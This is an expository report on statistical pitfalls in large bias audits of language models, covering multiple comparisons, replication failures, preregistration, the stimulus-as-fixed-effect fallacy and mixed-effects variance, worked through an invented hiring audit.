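# Multiple Comparisons and Mixed-Effects Models in Large Behavioral Audits of Language Models

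## What a behavioral audit measures and what its data look like

A behavioral audit is a study that infers a language model's tendencies from its responses to controlled inputs. An auditor writes a request, such as to rate a job application from 1 to 5, and sends it to the model many times, changing only one detail, such as the applicant's name. If the ratings differ between names by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference, because nothing else in the request changed. Auditors need only be able to send the model text and read its responses, without access to its training data or internal workings. They have used the method to study models in hiring, lending, legal advice and medicine.

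Some of these studies are now very large. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, planned 1,490,400 requests to five models about 2,484 résumés. An audit this large produces hundreds of comparisons, and some will look like findings by chance. Its responses also share prompts and names, so they carry less information than the same number of independent responses would. Corrections for multiple comparisons limit how many chance results an auditor reports as real. Mixed-effects models separate the effect of, for example, a group of names from variation among the particular prompts and names in the study.

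### From fictitious applicants to language models

The design comes from labor economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They gave half the résumés White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and half African-American-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and counted how often employers called back to arrange an interview. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 percent. Because the names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés were alike on average, so the gap of 3.2 percentage points had to come from the names or from chance. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews,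 but two actors differ in many ways besides race, and they know what the study is for.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer up to four different résumés, because an employer would notice the same résumé under two names. A language model ordinarily keeps no memory between requests, so an auditor can show it the same file under every name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, using the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and asked eight models for a hiring score from 1 to 5. The models generally scored women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above White ones. The work was later extended to 11 models, and Wharton's summary, *The Complexities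 of Auditing Large Language Models*, reports that many of the differences were a few percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the original more closely and asked each of 14 models whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no, for 24,024 pairs of profiles. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while the newer ones favored Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap. Researchers have also used the design outside hiring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audits six model families on the treatment of pain.

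The basic result in all of these studies is a contrast, which is one estimated difference for one model on one task, such as the average score under one group's names minus the average under a reference group's names. A contrast measures the response to a cue, and the choice of cue matters a good deal. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that their effects concerned how names sound, and that many African Americans do not have such distinctive names. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signaled a user's race to three models through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". The estimated difference between Black and White users changed in size with the cue, and sometimes in direction. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favorable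 answers with some cues and less favorable answers with others.

The users in that study are asking for advice, whereas a job applicant is someone the model reads about. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that audits of how a model treats its user need their own rules. Their first rule is that the versions of a request must match word for word apart from the cue. Dialect is the exception because the wording is itself the cue, so the versions can only ask for the same thing. Keita and colleagues knowingly changed several things at once. Their male versions had male names and pronouns but also adjectives like "decisive" where the female versions had "empathetic", and the models estimated salaries 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions. A follow-up on 300 résumés separated the effects of these changes. Where the name, title and pronouns had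 a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

Auditors must convert each response into a number before they can analyze it. A fixed rule is often enough. Keita and colleagues recorded a salary as given if the model stated one explicit annual amount, took the midpoint if it gave a range, and treated anything vaguer as missing. Prose is harder to convert. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) splits each of nearly a million résumé summaries into facts from the résumé and evaluative framing. For open-ended answers, many auditors use a judge model, a second language model that scores the first model's responses, for instance against a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. The resulting data reflect the judge's errors as well as the behavior under study.

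### Standard errors, p-values and power

The callback experiment is small enough to show what the basic statistical terms mean. Any average comes from a sample, and a different sample would have given a different average. The standard deviation describes how far single values typically lie from their mean. The standard error describes how far the mean itself would typically move if someone repeated the whole study. For *n* independent values,

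standard error = standard deviation / √*n*

*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar averages 106 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 30/√36 = 5. Halving it would take four times as many people.

The standard error of a difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Bertrand and Mullainathan had 2,435 résumés in each group, which makes the standard error of their 3.2-point gap about 0.78 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 1.7 to 4.7 points. If many researchers ran valid studies and each computed such an interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value.

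The null hypothesis is usually that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. The callback gap lies 4.1 standard errors from zero, and its p-value is below .0001.

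A very small p-value means that at least one of the assumptions in that definition fits the data badly. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, it does not show which one. The usual formula assumes that responses are independent. Bertrand and Mullainathan also made that assumption, then checked that their results stayed significant when they allowed callbacks from the same employer, or to the same first name, to be correlated.

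A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists. With the threshold at .05, 5 percent of tests of true null hypotheses produce one. The share of significant results that are false also depends on how many of the tested differences are real, so a significant result does not necessarily have a 5 percent chance of being false. Trained people often get this wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* and found misreadings in every group.

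Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when a difference of a given size exists. Bertrand and Mullainathan found callback rates in sales jobs of 8.37 percent for white-sounding women's names and 6.83 percent for Black-sounding ones, a gap of 1.54 points with a p-value of .35, but they had only about 500 résumés in each group. If the true gap in sales were 3.2 points, the same as the overall gap, a test on so few résumés would have had roughly an even chance of detecting it. The confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 4.8 points, which includes both no gap and a gap larger than the overall one, so the result is very weak evidence that sales employers treat the names alike.

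### The running example

This report uses an invented hiring audit as its running example. An auditor tests eight models on ten tasks, such as rating applicants for a nursing post or a warehouse job. Each task has 40 prompts, and each prompt combines one application file with one wording of the request, with a blank for the name. The auditor fills the blank with each of 120 names, 20 from each of six groups (a reference group and groups A to E), and uses the same names in every task. The auditor sends each completed prompt to each model five times, because a model that samples its words at random can answer identical inputs differently. These five responses are called repeats. Every response is a score from 1 to 5.

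- Responses per group, model and task: 40 prompts × 20 names × 5 repeats = 4,000
- Responses in all: 4,000 × 6 groups × 8 models × 10 tasks = 1,920,000
- Contrasts: 5 groups against the reference × 8 models × 10 tasks = 400

A few rows of the data might look like this:

| Model | Task | Prompt | Group | Name | Repeat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Nursing | N-01 | Reference | R-01 | 1 | 4 |
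| M1 | Nursing | N-01 | Reference | R-01 | 2 | 4 |
| M1 | Nursing | N-01 | A | A-01 | 1 | 4 |
| M1 | Nursing | N-02 | Reference | R-01 | 1 | 2 |
| M1 | Nursing | N-02 | A | A-01 | 1 | 3 |
| M1 | Warehouse | W-01 | A | A-01 | 1 | 5 |
| M2 | Nursing | N-01 | Reference | R-01 | 1 | 5 |

Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Prompts and names are crossed here. For example, application N-01 is sent under all 120 names, including R-01 and A-01. Models are crossed with both, since every model receives every combination. A factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other. Names are nested in groups, because A-01 signals only group A, and prompts are nested in tasks, because N-01 never appears in the warehouse task. Repeats are nested in each combination of model, prompt and name, so repeat 1 in the first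 row is unrelated to repeat 1 in the third.

Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, illustrate the same distinction with birds. Females that never leave their woodland are nested in woodlands, while years are crossed with woodlands because the researcher visits every woodland each year. Harrison and colleagues recommend tabulating the data to check which structure they have, and giving every unit a unique label. If an auditor numbered the names 1 to 20 within each group, software could treat name 7 in group A and name 7 in group B as the same name.

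Crossing also keeps the comparison fair. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, crossed 12 application profiles with 40 names in each of three domains. But in a side experiment with reworded instructions, names from different groups appeared on different applications. The rewording seemed to shift the contrast for Black names by −0.32, but the shift was only −0.01 when the groups were compared on the same applications.

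### What 400 simple tests would produce

Suppose that no model in the running example treats any group differently, and that the auditor treats the 4,000 scores for each group as independent and runs a simple test on each of the 400 contrasts. At the .05 level, the auditor should still expect 400 × .05 = 20 significant results. These could easily be mistaken for real findings, such as that one model underrates group B for nursing posts or that another favors group D for warehouse posts. Real audits also run many tests. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each of the two recruiter roles they assigned to the models. Gao and colleagues found race gaps of about 0.4 percentage points in two models, with p-values of .041 and .019, but neither gap was significant after they corrected for testing 14 models.

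Even the figure of 20 assumes that the p-values are correct, and they are not. A strong application gets high scores under almost any name. Because all six groups appear on the same 40 applications, the application's strength cancels out of the contrast, but the effects of individual names do not. If a model gives lower scores to one of the 20 names in group A for reasons unrelated to the group, this affects all 200 of that name's responses in a task, and no other group has the name to balance it. The true standard error is then larger than the formula gives. Standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing model evaluations.

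Another problem is that very minor effects can reach significance in large studies, as Greenland and colleagues warn. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the naive standard error of a contrast is √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000), or about 0.022 points, and any difference above 0.044 is significant. A true gap of 0.05 points, equivalent to one applicant in twenty scoring one point higher, would be significant about 61 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.1 points 99 percent of the time. An auditor of language models can enlarge a study at will by repeating prompts. Using 50 repeats instead of 5 lowers the threshold in the running example to 0.014 points without adding any new prompts or names.

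## Replication failures in psychology and the same habits in audits

If the auditor in the running example published only the 20 significant contrasts and left out the other 380, readers could not tell that chance would produce about 20. Psychologists long published mostly significant results, and in the 2010s large groups began repeating published studies to see how many of the results would replicate.

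### What the replication projects found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports that 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Each team tested one key result, used the original materials where it could get them, and publicly registered its plan before collecting data. Of the 100 original results, 97 were positive, but only 35 of those (36 percent) were significant in the same direction when repeated. The replications had an average power of 92 percent, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately estimated. The mean effect fell by about half, from a correlation of .403 to .197, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

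Results with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the 32 with an original p-value below .001, 20 replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a p-value above .04. Of the 49 tests of a simple difference, 23 replicated, compared with 8 of the 37 tests of an interaction, where a difference is larger in some conditions than in others. Auditors often make claims about interactions, for instance that a model's gap between two groups is wider for nursing posts than for warehouse posts.

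The larger Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence program (SCORE) followed, involving 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. Counted by paper, 49 percent replicated, and the median correlation fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications.

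The replication rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, which favors success because the original result was positive. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval, a test that a replication can fail by finding either a larger or a smaller effect.

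A replication can also fail when the effect is real. A test with 92 percent power to detect an effect has only about 39 percent power to detect one half that size. So if every effect in the Open Science Collaboration's sample had been real but half as large as first reported, a success rate close to 36 percent would have been likely. First estimates tend to be inflated when researchers publish mainly their significant results. But a uniform reduction in effect sizes doesn't explain all the results. In the one journal devoted to social psychology, the mean correlation fell by three quarters, from .29 to .07. Tyner and colleagues also found that for 9.7 percent of papers the replication was significant in a pattern opposite to the original, when only about 5 percent should be significant in any direction if all the effects were zero. Some effects probably differ between populations or settings.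 Neither project establishes how many of the original findings were false.

### Flexible analysis

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, had already shown how easily a researcher can produce a false finding. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and reported that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by birth date (p = .040). The participants were real and the reported analysis was accurate, but the researchers had left themselves free to choose among several analyses.

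They then simulated experiments with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per group. They counted how often at least one of the analyses a researcher might try came out significant. The last column of the table adds a similar choice an auditor could make.

| Choice left open | False positives | Similar choice in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Hiring score, suggested salary, or a mix |
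| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More names if the first run shows nothing |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | Adjusting for response length, or splitting by the gender of the name |
| Dropping one of three conditions, or keeping all | 12.6% | Leaving out one group of names |
| All four | 60.7% | |

Testing repeatedly during data collection raises the false positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each addition, and stops at significance or at 50 gets a false positive 22 percent of the time. An auditor who keeps adding responses until a contrast becomes significant is doing the same thing.

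*Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (Replication Index, 2022) reports that many later articles cited these results to suggest a high rate of false positives in psychology. The 61 percent is the false-positive rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms on an effect that does not exist. The simulations do not show how common that situation is, so they cannot establish the rate for psychology as a whole.

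A researcher can make the same mistake while running only one test, a problem the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the garden of forking paths. As *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarizes it, choosing a test based on the data can invalidate its p-value. Suppose the auditor in the running example looks over the averages, notices that one model gives group B low scores for nursing posts, and tests only that contrast. Even without meaning to search for anything, the auditor would have tested a different contrast if the data had come out differently. If all 400 true differences were zero and the tests were independent, the most extreme contrast would have an even chance of a p-value below .0017.

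Projects that give several analysts the same data show how much ordinary analytic choices affect results. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalyzed one claim from each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time, found no effect or an unclear one 24 percent of the time, and found the opposite effect 2 percent of the time. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses matched the original effect to within 0.05 standard deviations. Balaji and colleagues cite Bertran and others (2026), who found that AI agents analyzing a single dataset disagreed about as much as human teams do, and that their conclusions shifted with the model and assigned persona.

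### The same freedom in an audit

An auditor has all of these choices and several more, including the prompt wording, the model version, the judge model and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. An auditor can try another combination by changing a line of code, while a psychologist would have to recruit more people. Suppose an auditor tests one model on one task, comparing each of the five groups with the reference under four prompt wordings and two temperatures. That makes 40 tests. If the tests were independent and no group differed from the reference, the probability of at least one significant result would be 87 percent. The tests share names and applications, so the true probability is lower, but still far above 5 percent.

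Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 can follow a story about someone's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to zero when the researchers put an object on a box instead of in it. Similarly, Tonneau and colleagues found that the choice of cue in an audit could reverse the direction of a racial difference.

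In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions in research where a language model labels texts, much as a judge model scores responses in an audit. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 datasets, using five to seven prompts per task. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one supported by human labels of the same texts.

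A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the right combination of model and prompt. Of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, 94.4 percent had at least one combination that produced a significant difference. Of those for which the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and some combination made it significant in the wrong direction in 68.3 percent. Even with only the seven best models to choose from, a researcher could get a false positive for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels.

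Researchers who were not searching would also often have reached wrong conclusions. GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate, but with a randomly chosen prompt it still gave false positives for 26 percent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. It missed 32 percent of the real differences and got the direction of another 4 percent wrong. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, had almost the same false positive rate but missed 59 percent of the real differences. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a correct finding, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40 percent on average.

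Part of this error comes from how Baumann and colleagues define a false positive. If the human labels give a p-value of .06 and the model's labels give .04, they count a false positive, although the two estimates may hardly differ. The false positive rate peaked, at close to 70 percent, where the p-value from the human labels was just above .05. But false positives remained common far from that threshold, so the definition explains only some of them. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may label more accurately.

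Human labels partly solve the problem. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate fell to about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the model's errors lowered the rate to the intended 5 percent but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

These findings apply most directly to judge models, because a response can have a correct score that does not depend on which judge scores it. They apply less directly to the choice of prompt, because if a model favors group A under one wording and group B under another, both results may be true of that model. The auditor makes a mistake by presenting one of them as the model's general tendency, because that treats the few sampled prompts as if no others existed.

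### Preregistration and registered reports

Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to report every combination of model and prompt they tried, and to preregister their choices. Preregistering a study means filing a time-stamped plan in a registry before collecting the data. The plan sets out the hypotheses, the outcome, the rules for excluding data and the tests, so that readers can tell planned tests from improvised ones. In a registered report, before anyone knows the results, reviewers also assess the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study.

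Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports suffer less from selective publication and inflated false positives. But researchers choose the format themselves and may prefer it for hypotheses they are less sure of, so selective reporting may not account for the whole gap.

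Preregistration works because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that this condition does not hold for a model anyone can already query. A researcher can run the study, adjust the prompts until the result looks right, and then file the plan, and nothing in the registry would look unusual.

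Repeating the audit would not expose the problem either. A psychology replication usually recruits new participants, so a result that arose by chance tends to disappear. When an auditor sends the same prompts and names to the same model, only the variation between repeats is new. If three names in group A happened to get low scores under the chosen wording, they will probably get low scores again.

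### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose committing in advance to study a model that nobody can query yet. The researcher uses current models to settle the prompts, settings and tests, then files the plan with a rule stating which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the study on the first eligible model released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, for instance by naming the providers and excluding small or specialized versions.

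They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public language models were widely available, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs.

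Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations of prompt and settings, some with leading hints, on 20 models. They counted a false finding when a configuration labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time. On the next model released, 17 of 23 false findings on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries did not recur. They also followed their own protocol and filed a plan on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and only one of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did so again.

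The diary figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31 percent of runs. A conventional one-sided test would require 59, and only two of the 44 false findings reached 59 percent. About a quarter of all valid runs on this task met the 53 percent threshold. If they met it by chance, about three quarters of the false findings would have failed to recur, which is close to the 73 percent observed. Preregistration is meant to remove such lucky results, but the diary task is a poor guide to configurations that reliably mislead models. On the reviews, only about one run in nine met the threshold, yet 6 of the 23 false findings recurred, so some configurations probably pushed successive models in the same direction.

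A researcher might try to get around the protocol by registering whichever configuration had worked best so far, but in simulations by Thomas and colleagues, at least 60 percent of the false findings still failed to carry over. When they limited the eligible models to a single provider, the figure was at least 50 percent, though based on few cases. The protocol did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a real effect when they resampled the diaries so that the second day truly was lower more often. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after they filed their plan still gave a false finding under at least one configuration.

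The main difficulty for an audit is that the next model is a different subject. An employer who wants to know whether its current screening model treats applicants alike learns little from testing the successor. If a gap does not reappear, the original result may have been a false positive, or the developer may have changed the model's behavior. Gao and colleagues found a preference for White-sounding names only in GPT-3.5-turbo. Under this protocol, that result would look like a failed replication, although it may well be correct for that model.

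The protocol therefore suits claims about language models in general. For a claim about one model, an auditor could register the plan and then test the same model on new names and applications. This approach relies more on trust in the auditor, unless someone else chooses the new material after the auditor has filed the plan.

### Rerunning an audit

Audits are much easier to repeat than psychology experiments. The Open Science Collaboration worked for about three years to repeat 100 studies once each. Anyone with an audit's prompts and code who can pay for the responses can rerun it and change one choice at a time, such as the judge or the set of names. Auditors can do the same before publishing, then report the full range of results. Thomas and colleagues caution that a researcher also chooses which of these checks to run and report, so agreement among a few hand-picked variations proves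 little.

Lin warns that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, which can make a study impossible to replicate. He asks researchers to record the version, settings and date of their queries and to archive the raw responses. After a provider changes or withdraws a model, outsiders can still use those responses to recheck the statistics, but they cannot test whether other names or prompts would have given the same result. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone who keeps a copy can continue testing it.

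## Why many responses can amount to few observations

The 4,000 scores for each group and task in the running example come from only 40 prompts and 20 names, so they carry far less information about group A in general than 4,000 independent scores would. Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier in experiments on words.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the problem in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), using a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman that Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell in *Can We Count on LLMs?* Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be correct for the words tested, because some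 words are easier than others. Testing more people on the same words would strengthen each result, but neither would support a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

The fallacy is to analyze a random effect as if it were fixed. A fixed effect is a difference between the specific categories a study compares, such as nouns and verbs or two groups of applicants. A random effect is the deviation of one sampled unit, such as a word or name, from its population's average.

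Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments on words and found that ignoring the choice of words could, in extreme cases, raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended one. In social psychology, participants often respond to photographs of Black and White people, and Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, observed that researchers still seldom accounted for the choice of photographs. They recommended mixed-effects models that treat the participants and the photographs as samples.

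Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same thing in brain imaging. Of 100 experiments they reviewed, 63 drew conclusions about a wider category from a sample of stimuli, and they knew of no such study that had modeled both participants and stimuli as samples. In their simulations, the usual analysis exaggerated results most when many participants saw few stimuli. With 64 participants, 16 stimuli and moderate variation between stimuli, the correct analysis reduced the standardized effect by 67 percent on average. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, it reduced the effect by 17 percent. The usual analysis is correct when no two participants see the same stimulus. In an audit, that would mean writing a new prompt and drawing a new name for every response.

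Ball and colleagues demonstrated the fallacy by asking GPT-4 to count how often the word "mango" appeared in random lists of mangoes and peaches, using 500 lists per condition. For lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right 48.2 percent of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2 percent when it came after. Replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy in the question-first condition to 29.6 percent. The ordinary 95 percent margin of error on 48.2 percent is about 4.4 points, but it accounts only for the random choice of lists. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these scores are weak evidence about current ones. Still, for any model whose accuracy depends on the wording, a margin calculated this way is too narrow for a claim about how well the model counts in general.

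### The variance of a group difference

For a hiring audit, a short derivation shows how much the fallacy matters. Take one model and one task, and write each score as a sum of five parts:

score = group average + prompt strength + extra effect of the group on this prompt + deviation of the name + residual

When we subtract the reference group's average score from group A's, four things happen to the parts of the scores other than the group averages.

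- The prompt strengths cancel, as noted earlier.
- The effect of the group differs between prompts. The gap might be 0.2 points on one application and −0.1 on another. Averaging over *P* prompts divides the variance of this gap by *P*.
- The deviations of the names do not cancel. The average of *N* deviations has a variance of (variance between names)/*N*, and the two groups contribute one such term each.
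- The residual is whatever remains, mainly the randomness between repeats. Each group has *P* × *N* × *R* responses, where *R* is the number of repeats, and again there are two groups.

If the prompts, names and residuals are independent draws, their variances add up:

variance of the contrast = (variance of the group effect across prompts)/*P* + 2(variance between names)/*N* + 2(residual variance)/(*PNR*)

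The prompt term has no factor of 2 because the gap on a prompt is already a difference between two groups. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 points for the group effect across prompts, 0.10 for names and 0.80 for the residual. With 40 prompts, 20 names and 5 repeats, the terms are:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group effect across prompts | 0.15² / 40 | 0.00056 | 30% |
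| Names | 2 × 0.10² / 20 | 0.00100 | 53% |
| Residual | 2 × 0.80² / 4,000 | 0.00032 | 17% |
| Total | | 0.00188 | |

The standard error is √0.00188, or about 0.043 points. An auditor who treats all 4,000 scores per group as independent keeps only the residual term and gets √0.00032, or 0.018. (The earlier figure of 0.022 assumed a spread of 1 point across all scores, which includes the differences between strong and weak applications that cancel here.)

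With a standard error of 0.018, the auditor declares any difference above 0.035 points significant. But the estimate typically differs from the true value by 0.043 points, so when no true difference exists, it will still exceed 0.035 in either direction about 42 percent of the time. Across the 400 contrasts, the auditor should therefore expect about 168 false positives rather than 20. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve this, because the p-values going into the correction are far too small. Even dividing the .05 threshold by 400, a very strict correction, would leave about 45 false positives.

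Adding repeats makes the problem worse. With 50 repeats instead of 5, the true standard error barely falls, from 0.043 to 0.040, while the naive one falls from 0.018 to 0.006. The false positive rate rises to about 78 percent. The original 4,000 scores per group carry as much information as about 680 independent scores, and 40,000 carry as much as about 800.

Adding repeats cannot make up for a weak design either. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* that with a fixed set of stimuli, adding participants typically raises power only up to a maximum, which may be low. The same applies to repeats. In the running example, a correct test detects a true gap of 0.1 points about 63 percent of the time, and unlimited repeats would raise this only to 72 percent.

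A model might score a particular name low on a particular application every time. Repeats do not average out such a deviation, but the formula treats it as part of the residual, as if they did. If half of the residual variance were of this kind, the standard error would be 0.050.

The simple test would be correct for a narrower estimand (the quantity a study sets out to estimate). If the question were only whether the model scores these 20 names below those 20 on these 40 prompts, the names and prompts would be fixed. The right standard error would then be 0.018, though few readers would care about that question. An employer that always uses the same instructions could reasonably treat their wording as fixed, but its future applicants will have different names and files.

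Treating names and prompts as random effects also assumes that they resemble a random sample. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that papers on sampling stimuli have tended to make this assumption implicitly and offer little guidance on choosing stimuli. If an auditor chose 40 prompts because they seemed likely to reveal bias, the standard error describes how the result would vary across other prompts chosen for that reason, but not across the prompts that employers write.

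### Comparing a product with itself

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured false positive rates on real models. They studied generative surveys, in which language models play consumers and react to marketing messages. Each simulated consumer had a profile, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income, and said yes or no when asked if they were interested in a product that a customer had asked about. Helm and Priebe collected 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers and split them in half. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant difference between the responses to them is a false positive.

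They applied two standard tests for paired data. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer one message to the other and compares that count with what coin tosses would give. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes the size of each preference into account. At a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent, both tests gave false positives more than 80 percent of the time in some configurations. In a breakdown by model with 50 shoppers and five or ten paraphrases, the sign test gave false positives 31 to 72 percent of the time for nine of the ten models, while the tenth model answered yes to everything.

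The tests fail because they treat the shoppers as independent, although they all read the same paraphrases. If one half happens to contain more appealing sentences, most shoppers will lean toward it. Helm and Priebe estimated that between 9 and 48 percent of the variance due to wording was common to all shoppers, depending on the model.

They propose a permutation test that treats the paraphrase, and not the shopper, as the unit:

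1. Pair each paraphrase of message A with one of message B. For each shopper, calculate the share of repeats answered yes under each, and subtract one share from the other.
2. Average these differences over all shoppers, which leaves one number per pair of paraphrases.
3. Average those numbers to get the overall difference.
4. Reverse the sign of each pair's number at random, as if the labels A and B had been swapped, and average again. Do this many times.
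5. The p-value is the share of these averages that lie at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the breakdown with 50 shoppers, this test gave false positives 2 to 8 percent of the time.

The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the messages do not differ, swapping the labels within any pair leaves the probability of every result unchanged. A difference of 0.1 is then as likely as one of −0.1. This is reasonable for the sneakers, since both sides come from one pool of paraphrases. Two different products can violate the assumption even if their average appeal is equal. For example, most boot paraphrases might do slightly better than the sneaker ones and a few much worse. The average difference could then be zero, but the individual differences would be lopsided, and the p-value would be only approximate.

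The statistical model that Helm and Priebe use to justify the permutation test does not quite fit their experiment. It assigns the same wording effect to both paraphrases in a pair, so the effect would cancel out of each shopper's difference and could not cause false positives in the sign test. The sign test's high false positive rates imply that each paraphrase has its own effect. The permutation test is still valid as long as the effects on both sides are independent draws from the same distribution.

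The sign-flip test also needs enough paraphrases. Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and even when all five differences point the same way, two of the 32 patterns are at least as extreme. The smallest exact p-value is therefore 2/32 = .0625, so no result can be significant at .05. Helm and Priebe report some significant results with five pairs only because their program draws the patterns at random instead of going through all 32. With six pairs, the smallest exact p-value is .031.

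This affects how to read their advice to spend a budget on paraphrases before repeats. When they compared sneakers with boots using 50 shoppers, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model showed a significant difference in 49 percent of samples with 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats, and in all samples with 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats. Part of that gain arises because the minimum p-value no longer limits the result. But their simulations across many budgets also support the advice, as does the variance formula whenever wording matters more than repeats.

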